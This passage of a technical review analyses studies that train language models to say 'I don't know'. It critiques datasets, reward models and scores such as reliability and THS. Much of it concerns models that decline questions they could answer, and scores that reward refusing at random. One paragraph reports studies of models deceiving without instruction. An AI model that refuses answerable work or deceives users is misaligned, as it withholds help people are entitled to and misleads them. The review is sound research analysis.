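Training raised the honesty score of all six models to around 70%, while the effect of prompting varied widely. Prompting lowered Llama-2-Chat 7B's accuracy by more than 24 points and made Qwen stop giving valid replies. Yang and colleagues describe accuracy after training as comparable across models, which is fair for the Llama models but not for Baichuan2, which lost 7.6 points. They also report that larger models tend to learn more from the refusals in the training data. The gain in prudence over prompting does grow with size, but mainly because larger models abstained less when prompted. Prudence after training shows no such trend, at 56.04% for 7B, 58.91% for 13B and 51.44% for 70B.

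The researchers tested whether training had made the models less helpful in general by giving them 1,320 other requests, for tasks such as summaries, code and emails. Auto-J, a model trained to rate replies, gave the original model 5.56 out of 10, the verbal Confidence model 5.54 and the Multisample model 5.52. GPT-4, from OpenAI, gave them 8.62, 8.61 and 8.56. The largest drop was in GPT-4's ratings for code, from 6.11 to about 5.7. This test left out the instruction that permits refusal, so it shows that the habit of abstaining did not carry over to ordinary requests made without it. A developer who kept the instruction for all requests could get a different result. The researchers also tried 700 prompts that might elicit harmful replies, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged none of the replies unsafe before or after training.

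On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, the models trained on TriviaQA hardly ever abstained, with prudence of 2.60% for the verbal Confidence scheme and 9.53% for Multisample. The researchers then added 284 MMLU questions to the training data. Prudence rose to only 14.64% with Confidence. With Multisample it rose to 78.95%, but over-conservativeness reached 44.61% and accuracy fell from 49.90% to 33.73%.

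The labelling rules probably explain much of the difference. A model that picks one of four options at random will be right at least once in ten tries with probability

$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 0.94.$$

A threshold of 0.1 would therefore label almost every such question as known, even if the model were only guessing. Multisample would replace about three-quarters of the same guesses with refusals, which would teach the model to decline these questions and others that it gets right less than half the time.

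### What a wrong answer is taken to mean

Yang and colleagues say they need two assumptions to infer what a model knows from what it writes, and they call the inference "far from perfect".

"Alignment for Honesty" first assumes that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be made up than to reflect a false belief. The paper defines honesty as saying what one believes, whether or not it is true, so training a model to decline a question would make it less honest if it had learned a false answer and believed it. The paper makes this assumption for datasets like TriviaQA and excludes TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions.

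One of the paper's examples fits the assumption well. The question was which conductor had married one of the sisters portrayed in the film about the musicians Hilary and Jacqueline du Pré. The answer is Daniel Barenboim. At temperature 0, the original model named the actor John Gielgud, and in three samples at temperature 1 it named Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis. Answers that change each time look invented, which is also consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess when they are uncertain. But the labels ignore this disagreement. Ten identical wrong answers, which would look more like a false belief, lead to the same refusal as ten different ones. Counting how often the wrong answers agree would be a simple test of the assumption.

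Yang and colleagues also assume that models do not lie, meaning that a model generally does not give wrong information when it "knows" the right answer, unless someone has prompted or fine-tuned it to do so or put it in a special context. Later work has found exceptions in fairly ordinary contexts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The models got some wrong, and 10% to 40% of these wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. The experiment shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are in everyday use. *HACK* (2025) treats these errors as a separate class from those due to missing knowledge. Because of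 them, the wording around a question can change its label from known to unknown in the labelling schemes.

An error of this kind is not necessarily a lie. Yuqing Yang, the first author of *Alignment for Honesty*, later studied wrong answers that a model could recognise as wrong. In one example from *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025), a model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but contradicts this when asked separately about her birthplace. The three models tested, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, retracted at most 26% of such answers when allowed to continue writing.

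Yang and Jia then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones on other datasets. It did poorly at separating the models' own right and wrong answers, but it was much better at predicting which answers they would take back. The models took back their answers more than 70% of the time when the researchers shifted the activations towards "incorrect", and almost never when they shifted them towards "correct". Yang and Jia conclude that the models treated their wrong answers as true while writing them. This supports the assumption that the models were not lying, but it contradicts the idea that a model with the right knowledge will use it. It also makes an invention harder to distinguish from a false belief, since a model may treat an answer it has just invented as true.

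There is now also some evidence that models deceive without being told to. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested models on harmless prompts for bias towards a hidden objective and for mismatches between a model's beliefs and its statements. They report that greater model capacity did not always reduce deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) collected cases in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct deceived without being instructed to. Probes trained on these cases also detected instructed deception almost perfectly, which suggests that the two kinds of deception have something in common inside the model.

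Wu and colleagues used specially built questions about finding contacts, so their results are weak evidence of how often a model would deceive on trivia. If a model did deceive on a trivia question, all three labelling schemes would wrongly count its answer as a lack of knowledge, and training would teach it to claim that it could not answer.

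## Learning from preferences between answering and abstaining

R-Tuning and the labelling schemes in *Alignment for Honesty* train a model to imitate a reply without also showing it a worse reply to avoid. Two studies from 2024 found that this can make models too cautious. A model that only copies refusals may learn to refuse in general, so it also needs examples in which answering is better than abstaining.

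Cheng and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with several methods that learn from preferences between answering and abstaining, and presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), from the X-LANCE lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, builds a reinforcement-learning method on the same idea. Both teams worked mainly with Llama-2-Chat 7B.

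### The Idk dataset

Cheng and colleagues call their training set the Idk ("I don't know") dataset. As is common in these methods, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and applied a threshold, counting a question as known only if all ten answers were right (a known threshold of 1.0). They used 78,899 questions for training, 8,763 for validation and 11,313 for testing. For Llama-2-Chat 7B, 45.05% of the test questions counted as known.

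Such a strict rule labels many questions unknown that the model usually gets right. Xu and colleagues also tested Llama-2-Chat 7B on the 11,313 questions in TriviaQA's development set, and it answered 58.9% correctly without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's question). A model that followed the Idk labels perfectly, declining every question labelled unknown, would therefore give about 14 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the model did before this training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, by Zhu, Ma and colleagues, cites the Idk results as evidence of excessive abstention but uses 45.05% as the accuracy before training, which makes the loss look smaller than it was.

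The team trained the supervised version for ten passes through the data and kept the model from the pass that did best on the validation questions. Every answer in the targets came from the model itself, so this training did not teach it facts it lacked, unlike the long training in the PaLM experiment.

### Four other ways to use the labels

For direct preference optimization (DPO), Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of the Idk data. They then sampled several replies from this half-trained model to each question in the other half. If the question was known, they paired a right answer (chosen) with the refusal (rejected). If it was unknown, they paired the refusal (chosen) with one of the model's wrong answers (rejected). With y⁺ for the chosen reply and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

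$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the half-trained model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered a reply's probability, so the loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

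These pairs never use a right answer as the rejected reply, even when the question is labeled "unknown". Suppose a question has that label although the model gets it right nine times in ten. Supervised tuning trains the model to refuse the question, while DPO only trains it to prefer the refusal to the occasional wrong answer. This may partly explain why DPO keeps more right answers.

The loss also depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies. It can therefore fall while the chosen reply becomes less likely, if the rejected reply's likelihood falls further. This may be why the DPO model sometimes failed to write out the refusal properly. The researchers fixed the problem by adding the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen replies, with a weight of 0.01.

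For **best-of-10**, they used the same kind of pairs to train a reward model r with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\bigr).$$

At test time, the half-trained model generates ten replies, some of which may be refusals. The reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring reply is used. For PPO, the researchers used the same reward model to train the half-trained model further on replies it generated during training.

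**Hindsight instruction relabelling** fine-tunes the model on questions preceded by an instruction that states a "knowledge expression confidence level", instead of on pairs. The researchers built ten versions of the Idk dataset, with known thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. The level is 1.1 minus the threshold, so 0.1 goes with the strictest labels and 1.0 with the most lenient. They added an eleventh version, with level 0, in which every reply is a refusal, and fine-tuned the model on all eleven together. A user can then make the model more or less cautious by changing the level in the instruction.

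### Results on TriviaQA

The main measure is the truthful rate. It is the share of all questions that the model either answers correctly or declines when their label is "unknown". These are the results for Llama-2-Chat 7B, in percent:

| Method | Right answers | Unknown questions declined | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the labels perfectly | 45.05 | 54.95 | 100.00 |
| Prompting | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 |
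| Supervised tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 |
| Instruction relabelling | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 |

DPO gave almost 11 more right answers per 100 questions than supervised tuning, and its truthful rate was 3 points higher. It also beat prompting on all three measures. In prompting, the untrained model was told it could say "I don't know". More examples to imitate did not recover the right answers lost in supervised tuning. Instruction relabelling, also a form of supervised tuning, used eleven versions of the data and gave slightly fewer right answers than ordinary supervised tuning.

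The truthful rate favors cautious models because it gives full credit for declining any question labeled "unknown", even one the model would get right nine times in ten. A model that always abstained would score 54.95%, only slightly less than the untrained model would get by answering everything. Yet even by this measure, supervised tuning made the model too cautious. It declined 65.4% of the questions, although only 55.0% were labeled "unknown", and its refusals included 43% of the known questions.

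The team's code repository, OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know*, contains a breakdown that matches the best-of-10 row, although it appears beside a command for the supervised model. By those figures, best-of-10 declined to answer 52.1% of all questions and 26% of the known ones. Compared with supervised tuning, it gave about 10 more right answers and 3.5 more wrong ones per 100 questions. But it writes and scores ten replies to every question, and the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

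DPO's advantage in truthful rate is less certain than its gain in right answers. Without the added supervised loss, its truthful rate was 66.14%, slightly below prompting. With weights on that loss from 0.01 to 1.0, the rate ranged from 75.55% to 77.89%, between 1 and 3 points above supervised tuning. The main results report the highest of these figures, which suggests that the researchers chose the weight by looking at the test questions. The marking may also account for part of the shortfall without the added loss, because the program looked for the fixed refusal and would have counted a reworded one as a wrong answer.

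The table also omits the model from which DPO, best-of-10 and PPO all started, which had supervised tuning on only half the data. That model may already have been less cautious than the one tuned on all the data, in which case preference training added less than it appears to.

### A later test with images

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, an older model that answers questions about images. They set the threshold for counting a question as known at 0.7 and tested on 3,000 questions, 60% of which were known. Besides DPO, they tried two related methods. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) removes the fixed starting model from DPO's formula, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines the supervised loss with a preference loss.

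Each model first received the question alone, then the question with permission to abstain and two worked examples. The table gives right answers and truthful rates for the 7B model, in percent.

| Method | Bare question: right / truthful | With permission and examples: right / truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8 / 47.6 | 45.5 / 57.9 |
| Supervised tuning | 34.4 / 67.1 | 27.6 / 64.4 |
| DPO | 51.9 / 57.4 | 45.3 / 63.1 |
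| CPO | 44.4 / 58.3 | 42.8 / 67.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 / 60.0 | 40.0 / 66.5 |

All three preference methods kept more right answers than supervised tuning, as they had in the Idk experiments. But when the prompt contained only the question, supervised tuning had the highest truthful rate by 7 points, although Song and colleagues describe ORPO's 60.0% as the leading score. DPO had undone most of the abstention that supervised tuning taught. Out of every 100 questions, 40 were unknown to the model, and DPO declined 5.5 of these, against 32.7 for supervised tuning. The 13B model showed the same pattern, with supervised tuning ahead when the prompt contained only the question (73.5% against 66.2% for ORPO) and ORPO ahead when it included permission and examples (76.6% against 67.3%).

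Preference learning therefore preserves correct answers fairly consistently, but it can push a model back towards guessing. In this experiment, its effect on the truthful rate depended on the prompt.

### Larger models

Cheng and colleagues also repeated supervised tuning with larger versions of Llama-2-Chat, relabelling the questions for each. The figures are percentages of all test questions.

| Model | Right | Declined, unknown | Declined, known | Wrong | Truthful rate |
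|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.75 |
| 13B | 33.92 | 41.43 | 17.45 | 7.20 | 75.35 |
| 70B | 57.78 | 22.68 | 10.78 | 8.66 | 80.55 |

They conclude that larger models are better at telling which questions they know. The 70B model's truthful rate is almost 6 points higher than the 7B model's (its parts add up to 80.46%, slightly less than the printed total). But a larger model also knows more answers, which raises the truthful rate even if it is no better at judging when to abstain. About 29% of the 7B model's refusals were to known questions, compared with 32% for the 70B model. This comparison is slightly unfair to the 70B model, which knows more and so has more known questions to decline by mistake. The 70B model's precision was higher, at 87% against 83%.

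The training procedure also differed. For the 70B model, the researchers kept the version from the last pass through the data because the version with the lowest validation loss declined many questions it could answer. This choice probably raised the 70B model's score, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback

Xu and colleagues aim for what they call reliability, which they judge by what a user gains or loses. A right answer is best, a refusal comes next, and a wrong answer is worst. They prefer this goal to honesty about what a model knows, because a more honest model may not be more helpful or make fewer errors. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), creates preference pairs from the model's own samples, without human raters.

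Where they can check the answers, they sample several replies to each question and choose the pair as follows:

| Right answers among the samples | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| All | Right answer | Refusal |
| Some | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| None | Refusal | Wrong answer |

If the model produced no refusal of its own, they use one of 50 that ChatGPT wrote.

This rule treats partly known questions differently than the Idk dataset does. If three of ten answers are right, Cheng and colleagues label the question unknown and train the model to prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues train it to prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and leave refusal out of the comparison. Their rule needs no threshold for counting a question as known, but the pairs don't directly show whether the model should attempt a partly known question. The reward model has to learn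 this from questions on which all or none of the sampled answers were right.

Without reference answers, the researchers check how many samples agree. If the most common answer makes up more than half of the samples, they use an answer as the chosen reply and a refusal as the rejected one. If it makes up less than half, they do the reverse. This method has the same weakness as the entropy rule in R-Tuning-U, because a model that repeats one wrong answer will learn to keep giving it.

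The researchers first trained a reward model on ordinary human preferences for helpful replies, then on their new pairs. They used it in PPO to train the model that answers questions, which I will denote π in the formula below, with π₀ for the original model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y\mid x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\bigr].$$

R is the reward model's score for reply y to question x. The second term is a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original.

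The main experiment used arithmetic, where a calculator can supply the answers. The team generated 10,000 problems for the reward model, 3,000 for PPO and 1,000 for testing. They also trained on the questions, but not the answers, from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A separate experiment used 20,000 training questions from TriviaQA.

### Testing the reward model

To see whether the reward model had learned when to prefer a refusal, the researchers built new pairs from test questions. They counted how often it gave the chosen reply the higher score. A random choice would be right half the time. These are the results on arithmetic, in percent:

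| Training data for the reward model | All samples right | None right | Some right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 73.9 | 49.9 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Plus arithmetic pairs | 90.3 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Plus arithmetic and GSM8K pairs | 88.4 | 84.7 | 76.4 | 84.3 |

A reward model that always preferred answers to refusals would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second. This reward model's high scores in both mean that it could distinguish problems the language model could solve from those it couldn't. Its average on GSM8K pairs was lower, at 67.1%.

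After RLKF, the model declined about 4% of addition problems and 90% of multiplication problems. However, it could have learned much of this pattern from the operation and the number of digits, without estimating its own chance of success.

### The reliability score

Xu and colleagues measure accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and truthfulness, the share either answered correctly or declined. Unlike the truthful rate in the Idk study, truthfulness gives credit for every refusal, whether or not the model knew the answer. The reliability score combines the two measures, using the share of questions answered as the weight:

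$$\text{reliability}=\text{answer rate}\times\text{truthfulness}+(1-\text{answer rate})\times\text{accuracy}.$$

On TriviaQA, the RLKF model had an accuracy of 50.1% and a truthfulness of 81.9%. The difference, 31.8%, is the share it declined, so its answer rate was 68.2%. Its reliability was therefore

$$0.682\times 81.9+0.318\times 50.1\approx 71.8.$$

The formula becomes simpler if d is the share declined. Since truthfulness is accuracy plus d, and the answer rate is 1 − d,

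$$\text{reliability}=\text{accuracy}+d(1-d).$$

The second term depends only on d, the share of questions the model declines, and is largest when d is one half. A model can therefore raise its score by declining at random. Suppose it answers every question and gets 60% right, so its reliability is 60. If it declines a fifth of the questions at random, its accuracy falls to 48%, but the second term adds 16 points, so its reliability rises to 64.

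Each refusal also adds less to the score as refusals become more common. If the model already declines a share d of the questions, declining one more adds about 1 − 2d and subtracts p, the chance that the model would have been right, so it raises the score only if p < 1 − 2d. When the model hasn't declined any questions, declining one raises the score unless the model is certain to get it right. Once the model declines more than half, another refusal lowers the score even if the model has no chance of answering correctly.

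A simpler version in the paper avoids this problem by replacing the answer rate with a fixed weight α, which represents how much the user minds errors. The score is then accuracy plus αd, so declining raises the expected score whenever p is below α. This is the same break-even rule, with α equal to L/(1 + L).

### What knowledge feedback achieved

The table gives the results in percent, with wrong answers and refusals calculated from accuracy and truthfulness. The cautious prompt is Meta's default system prompt for Llama-2-Chat, which tells the model not to share false information when it doesn't know the answer. "Helpfulness PPO" used the same training questions as RLKF but a reward model trained without the new pairs. The last column is right answers minus wrong answers, which is the score when L = 1.

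| Test and method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Reliability | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no system prompt | 58.9 | 38.8 | 2.3 | 61.1 | 20.1 |
| TriviaQA, cautious prompt | 42.4 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 59.2 | 6.1 |
| TriviaQA, helpfulness PPO | 51.7 | 36.7 | 11.6 | 62.0 | 15.0 |
| TriviaQA, RLKF | 50.1 | 18.1 | 31.8 | 71.8 | 32.0 |
| Arithmetic, no system prompt | 36.1 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 40.4 | −23.3 |
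| Arithmetic, cautious prompt | 24.1 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 48.8 | −6.9 |
| Arithmetic, helpfulness PPO | 27.4 | 40.9 | 31.7 | 49.1 | −13.5 |
| Arithmetic, rule-based PPO | 27.6 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 51.6 | −4.8 |
| Arithmetic, supervised tuning | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 14.6 |
| Arithmetic, RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 20.0 |

The TriviaQA result is the best evidence for the method. The RLKF model gave half as many wrong answers as the helpfulness PPO model and only 1.6 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Since the two differed in their reward models, the new pairs probably account for most of the improvement. Compared with the original model without a system prompt, the RLKF model gave about 9 fewer right answers and about 21 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

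On arithmetic, supervised tuning had a higher reliability score than RLKF, 61.2 against 56.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it improved reliability on arithmetic, and object that it failed to generalise, since it declined about 80% of the GSM8K problems. (Their comparison with supervised tuning gives the cautious prompt a reliability of 46.6 on arithmetic, but the formula and their main results both give 48.8.)

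Supervised tuning scored highest on this measure because it made the model better at arithmetic. It raised accuracy to 52.4%, from 36.1% for the original model without a system prompt, and the tuned model declined fewer than 10% of the problems. But it also gave three times as many wrong answers as the model trained with RLKF. RLKF is better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one.

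This result also complicates the claim that imitation makes models too cautious. The supervised model learned to copy the chosen reply in each RLKF pair, which is a right answer whenever at least one sample was right. In the Idk dataset, the target is a refusal if even one sample was wrong. The arithmetic model declined about 10% of its test problems, while the Idk model declined 65% of its trivia questions. The tasks differ, but the way each dataset labels partly known questions probably explains much of the gap.

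Xu and colleagues also compared RLKF with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and describe GPT-4o as significantly less reliable on harder problems. But in their figures GPT-4o has the higher reliability score for every operation, though only by 49.8 to 47.8 on multiplication. The 47.8 uses the RLKF model's answer rate for all of arithmetic, and using its rate for multiplication alone would lower the score to 17.5. Yet the RLKF model got fewer than 2% of the multiplications wrong, compared with about half for GPT-4o, so a user who wanted to avoid errors would prefer the RLKF model for multiplication.

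The rule-based PPO baseline had no reward model. It received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so it was trained to maximise the score in the last column of the table. It scored −4.8, while RLKF scored 20.0. Such a large gap suggests the baseline's training stopped too early. PPO made one pass through a few thousand questions, and RLKF's reward model had already learned from 10,000 other arithmetic problems. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the simple reward.

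## Cleaning the training labels to prevent needless abstention

Zhu and colleagues kept supervised tuning and changed the labels, rather than using preference learning to change how a model learns from them. They argue that models abstain too often because the training data contain contradictions, so better data should fix the problem without preference pairs or a reward model. Most of the team worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory. They presented their method, CRaFT ("Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instructions Tuning"), at the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI in 2025. They tested it on two small Meta models, Llama-2-Chat 7B and the later Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

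### Two faults in the labels

Zhu and colleagues call the first fault static conflict. In their example, a model correctly places Chicago O'Hare airport in Chicago, but also places Chicago Rockford airport there, although it is in Rockford. The usual labelling pairs the O'Hare question with "Chicago" and the Rockford question with "I don't know". The model represents the two questions almost identically, so training it to decline one may teach it to decline both.

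To measure how common this is, the researchers took each question labelled unknown, found the known question with the most similar last-layer activations in the model, and checked whether the similarity exceeded a cutoff such as 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. For many unknown questions, it did. But the labels in the airport example are accurate, since the model knows where one airport is and not the other. Dropping the Rockford question from the training data doesn't help the model tell the two apart when a user asks about them.

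The second fault, dynamic conflict, arises during training. For example, the original model wrongly answers "one" when asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United", so the question is labelled "unknown". Partway through training, the model gives the right answer, three, but its target response in the training data is still "I don't know".

To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues used what they call rehearsal training. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered almost perfectly, then retested it on the whole training pool. They measured correctness as the probability the model gave to the right option. Of the 5,175 questions that started below 0.5, 3,571 (69%) improved.

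That figure overstates how many questions became known, because it counts any increase, even from 0.10 to 0.11. In the appendix's TriviaQA results, only 12% to 23% of low-scoring questions improved, depending on the amount of rehearsal. On MMLU, correctness rose for only about 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above. If low probabilities mostly rise and high ones mostly don't, the model may just have become less confident overall. Ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU gave Llama 3 fewer than 3 extra right answers per 100 test questions, although the low-scoring questions that improved made up a quarter of the training pool.

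Dynamic conflict can still matter a lot in other settings, such as the R-Tuning experiments on ParaRel, where OpenLLaMA-3B answered correctly far more often after ordinary tuning.

### How CRaFT chooses its examples

CRaFT builds its training set in four steps.

1. **Measure correctness and certainty.** On MMLU, correctness μ is the probability of the right option, and certainty σ is the negative entropy of the four option probabilities. It is 0 when the model is sure and about −1.39 when it spreads its probability evenly. On TriviaQA, the researchers sample ten answers. Here μ is the expected accuracy and σ is the average similarity in meaning between the answers, as scored by a small separate model.
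2. **Rehearse.** They fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers well, then measure again. The change in correctness is Δμ. (The main text misprints this as a difference between correctness and certainty.)
3. **Filter.** Questions with μ at or above the known threshold are candidates for "known". Those below it are candidates for "unknown" only if Δμ is negative. The rest are discarded, because the model may be learning them.
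4. **Rank.** The researchers keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest. They replace the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know" and fine-tune the original model, not the rehearsed copy.

Certainty helps with static conflict because it depends only on the model's output. Correctness also depends on the reference answer, which can differ between two questions that the model treats alike. Another explanation, given in the appendix, is that certainty varies smoothly with the activations, while correctness can jump when they barely change. On MMLU, however, both are smooth functions of the same option probabilities, so the reference answer is the more likely reason.

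The ranking also favours unknown questions that the model answers with low certainty. If a model confidently places Rockford airport in Chicago, the question ranks near the bottom of the list of unknowns, and CRaFT will probably discard it. The training set therefore contains few confident mistakes, even though users would find these the hardest to spot.

### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues also wanted a single score that would not rank a worse model above a better one. They constructed two models that each answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, but the first gives 20 wrong answers and the second gives 15. The second is plainly better, but both the honesty score from *Alignment for Honesty* and the truthful rate from the Idk study rank it lower.

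Their replacement, the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), starts from a graph with right answers on the horizontal axis and wrong answers on the vertical. The initial model is at (c₀, w₀) and the tuned model at (c, w). These two points and the origin form a triangle. The score is the triangle's area, counted as negative if the tuned model has a higher ratio of wrong to right answers than the initial one. Zhu and colleagues divide this by the area for a perfect model at (1, 0):

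$$\text{THS}=\frac{c\,w_0-w\,c_0}{1\cdot w_0-0\cdot c_0}=c-\frac{c_0}{w_0}\,w.$$

The score is right answers minus wrong answers, with wrong answers weighted by the initial model's ratio of right to wrong. If a model declines questions at random, c and w shrink in the same proportion and the score stays at 0. If it declines all the questions the initial model got wrong, and only those, and keeps all the right answers, it scores c₀.

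For Llama 3 on MMLU, the initial model was right on 66.8% of questions and wrong on 33.1%, a ratio of 2.02, so the score subtracts 2.02 points for each percentage point of wrong answers. CRaFT got 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong, for a score of about 34 (53.3 − 2.02 × 9.6). Training on plain correctness labels gave 63.9% right and 21.6% wrong, for a score of about 20.

THS sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, at c₀/w₀. Under the break-even rule, this makes the cut-off equal to the initial model's accuracy, which is also the cut-off implicit in the honesty score. L therefore depends on the model and the test instead of on the user. A wrong answer cancels out 0.86 right ones for Llama 2 on MMLU, but 4.1 for Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. A user has no reason to mind errors nearly five times as much just because the model is better or the questions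 are easier.

### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer right ones

The table compares CRaFT with plain correctness labels. Zhu and colleagues present this baseline as R-Tuning, although their version replaces unknown answers with refusals. All figures are percentages except THS. The models trained on MMLU were also tested on ARC-Challenge, but not trained on its questions.

| Test and model | Initial: right / wrong | Plain labels: right / wrong / declined | CRaFT: right / wrong / declined | THS: plain / CRaFT |
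|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 | 11.3 / 12.5 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 20.4 / 34.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 / 6.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 9.4 | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 | 12.2 / 21.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 | 19.7 / 23.3 |
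| TriviaQA, Llama 3 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 18.8 / 21.5 |

CRaFT has the higher THS in every row, but it also abstains more and gives fewer right answers. The only exception among the paper's eight comparisons is Llama 3 on Natural Questions. So the results do not support the claim that CRaFT reduces excessive abstention. On MMLU, Llama 3 lost about 3 right answers per 100 with plain labels and more than 13 with CRaFT.

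The extra abstention is at least selective. On MMLU, Llama 3 declined about 23 more questions per 100 with CRaFT than with plain labels, and gave 10.6 fewer right answers. Declining 23 more at random would have lost about 17 right answers. But most of the gain in THS comes from how heavily it penalizes wrong answers. If a wrong answer cancels one right answer (L = 1), CRaFT scores 43.7 on MMLU and plain labels score 42.3. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 does better with plain labels, 63.2 to 61.4.

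The researchers also tried each filter separately. With the certainty filter alone, both models gave almost 4 more right answers per 100 on TriviaQA than with plain labels, though also more wrong ones. This is the clearest sign in the paper that cleaner labels can reduce abstention. Adding the filter for dynamic conflict more than undid the gain, cutting Llama 2's right answers from 45.2% to 38.5% and Llama 3's from 49.1% to 43.5%. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the filter is meant to stop a model from learning to decline questions it can answer.

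One reason may be the proportion of refusals in the training data. All the abstention-tuned models were trained on four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one. In the pools the examples came from, Llama 3 had a correctness of at least 0.5 on 63% of the MMLU questions and 52% of the TriviaQA questions. A training set that is 80% refusals may therefore teach a model to abstain too often even if every label is right. Filtering changes which questions are in the set but not the proportion of refusals.

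This ratio also makes it unclear how Zhu and colleagues built the MMLU data. They describe a set of 5,000 questions, of which 4,000 would have to be unknown. With a known threshold of 0.5, at most 1,604 of Llama 3's questions would have passed the rehearsal filter, so either the threshold was above 0.5 or the training set was smaller than described. A higher threshold would label some questions unknown even though the model usually gets them right, which would help explain the extra abstention.

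The test prompt is another possible cause. The researchers gave the tuned models permission to say "I don't know" but asked the initial model only the plain question. When they gave the initial Llama 3 the same permission, its share of right answers on MMLU fell from 66.8% to 50.0%. This drop involved no training labels, and tuning on plain labels recovered most of it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar effect when researchers added "Unknown" to the options in multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In some tests, models chose it more than 40% of the time. Based on tests that replaced "Unknown" with a synonym or a random word, the paper attributes this more to the extra option than to its meaning.

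### Choosing examples by their gradients

*GRAIT*, published in April 2025 by several of the same researchers, selects examples by how they would change the model. The gradient of an example's loss shows how the loss responds to small changes in each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. With learning rate η, a step on example x lowers the loss on example u by about

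$$\eta\;g_x\cdot g_u,$$

where g stands for each example's gradient.

The researchers split the questions into known and unknown at a threshold of 0.5. They pair each unknown question with "I don't know", compute the gradient gₓ for that pair, and take its dot product with ḡ_U, the average gradient for all the unknown questions. They keep the questions with the highest gₓ · ḡ_U, since training on these should do most to teach the model to abstain on unknown questions in general.

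They then estimate the side effects. They pair the known questions with "I don't know" as well and compute the average gradient ḡ_K. If gₓ · ḡ_K is large, training on x would also push the model to decline questions it knows. The weight of each refusal in the loss therefore depends on

$$s(x)=g_x\cdot(\bar g_U-\bar g_K),\qquad \omega(x)=\frac{e^{s(x)/T}}{\text{average of }e^{s/T}},$$

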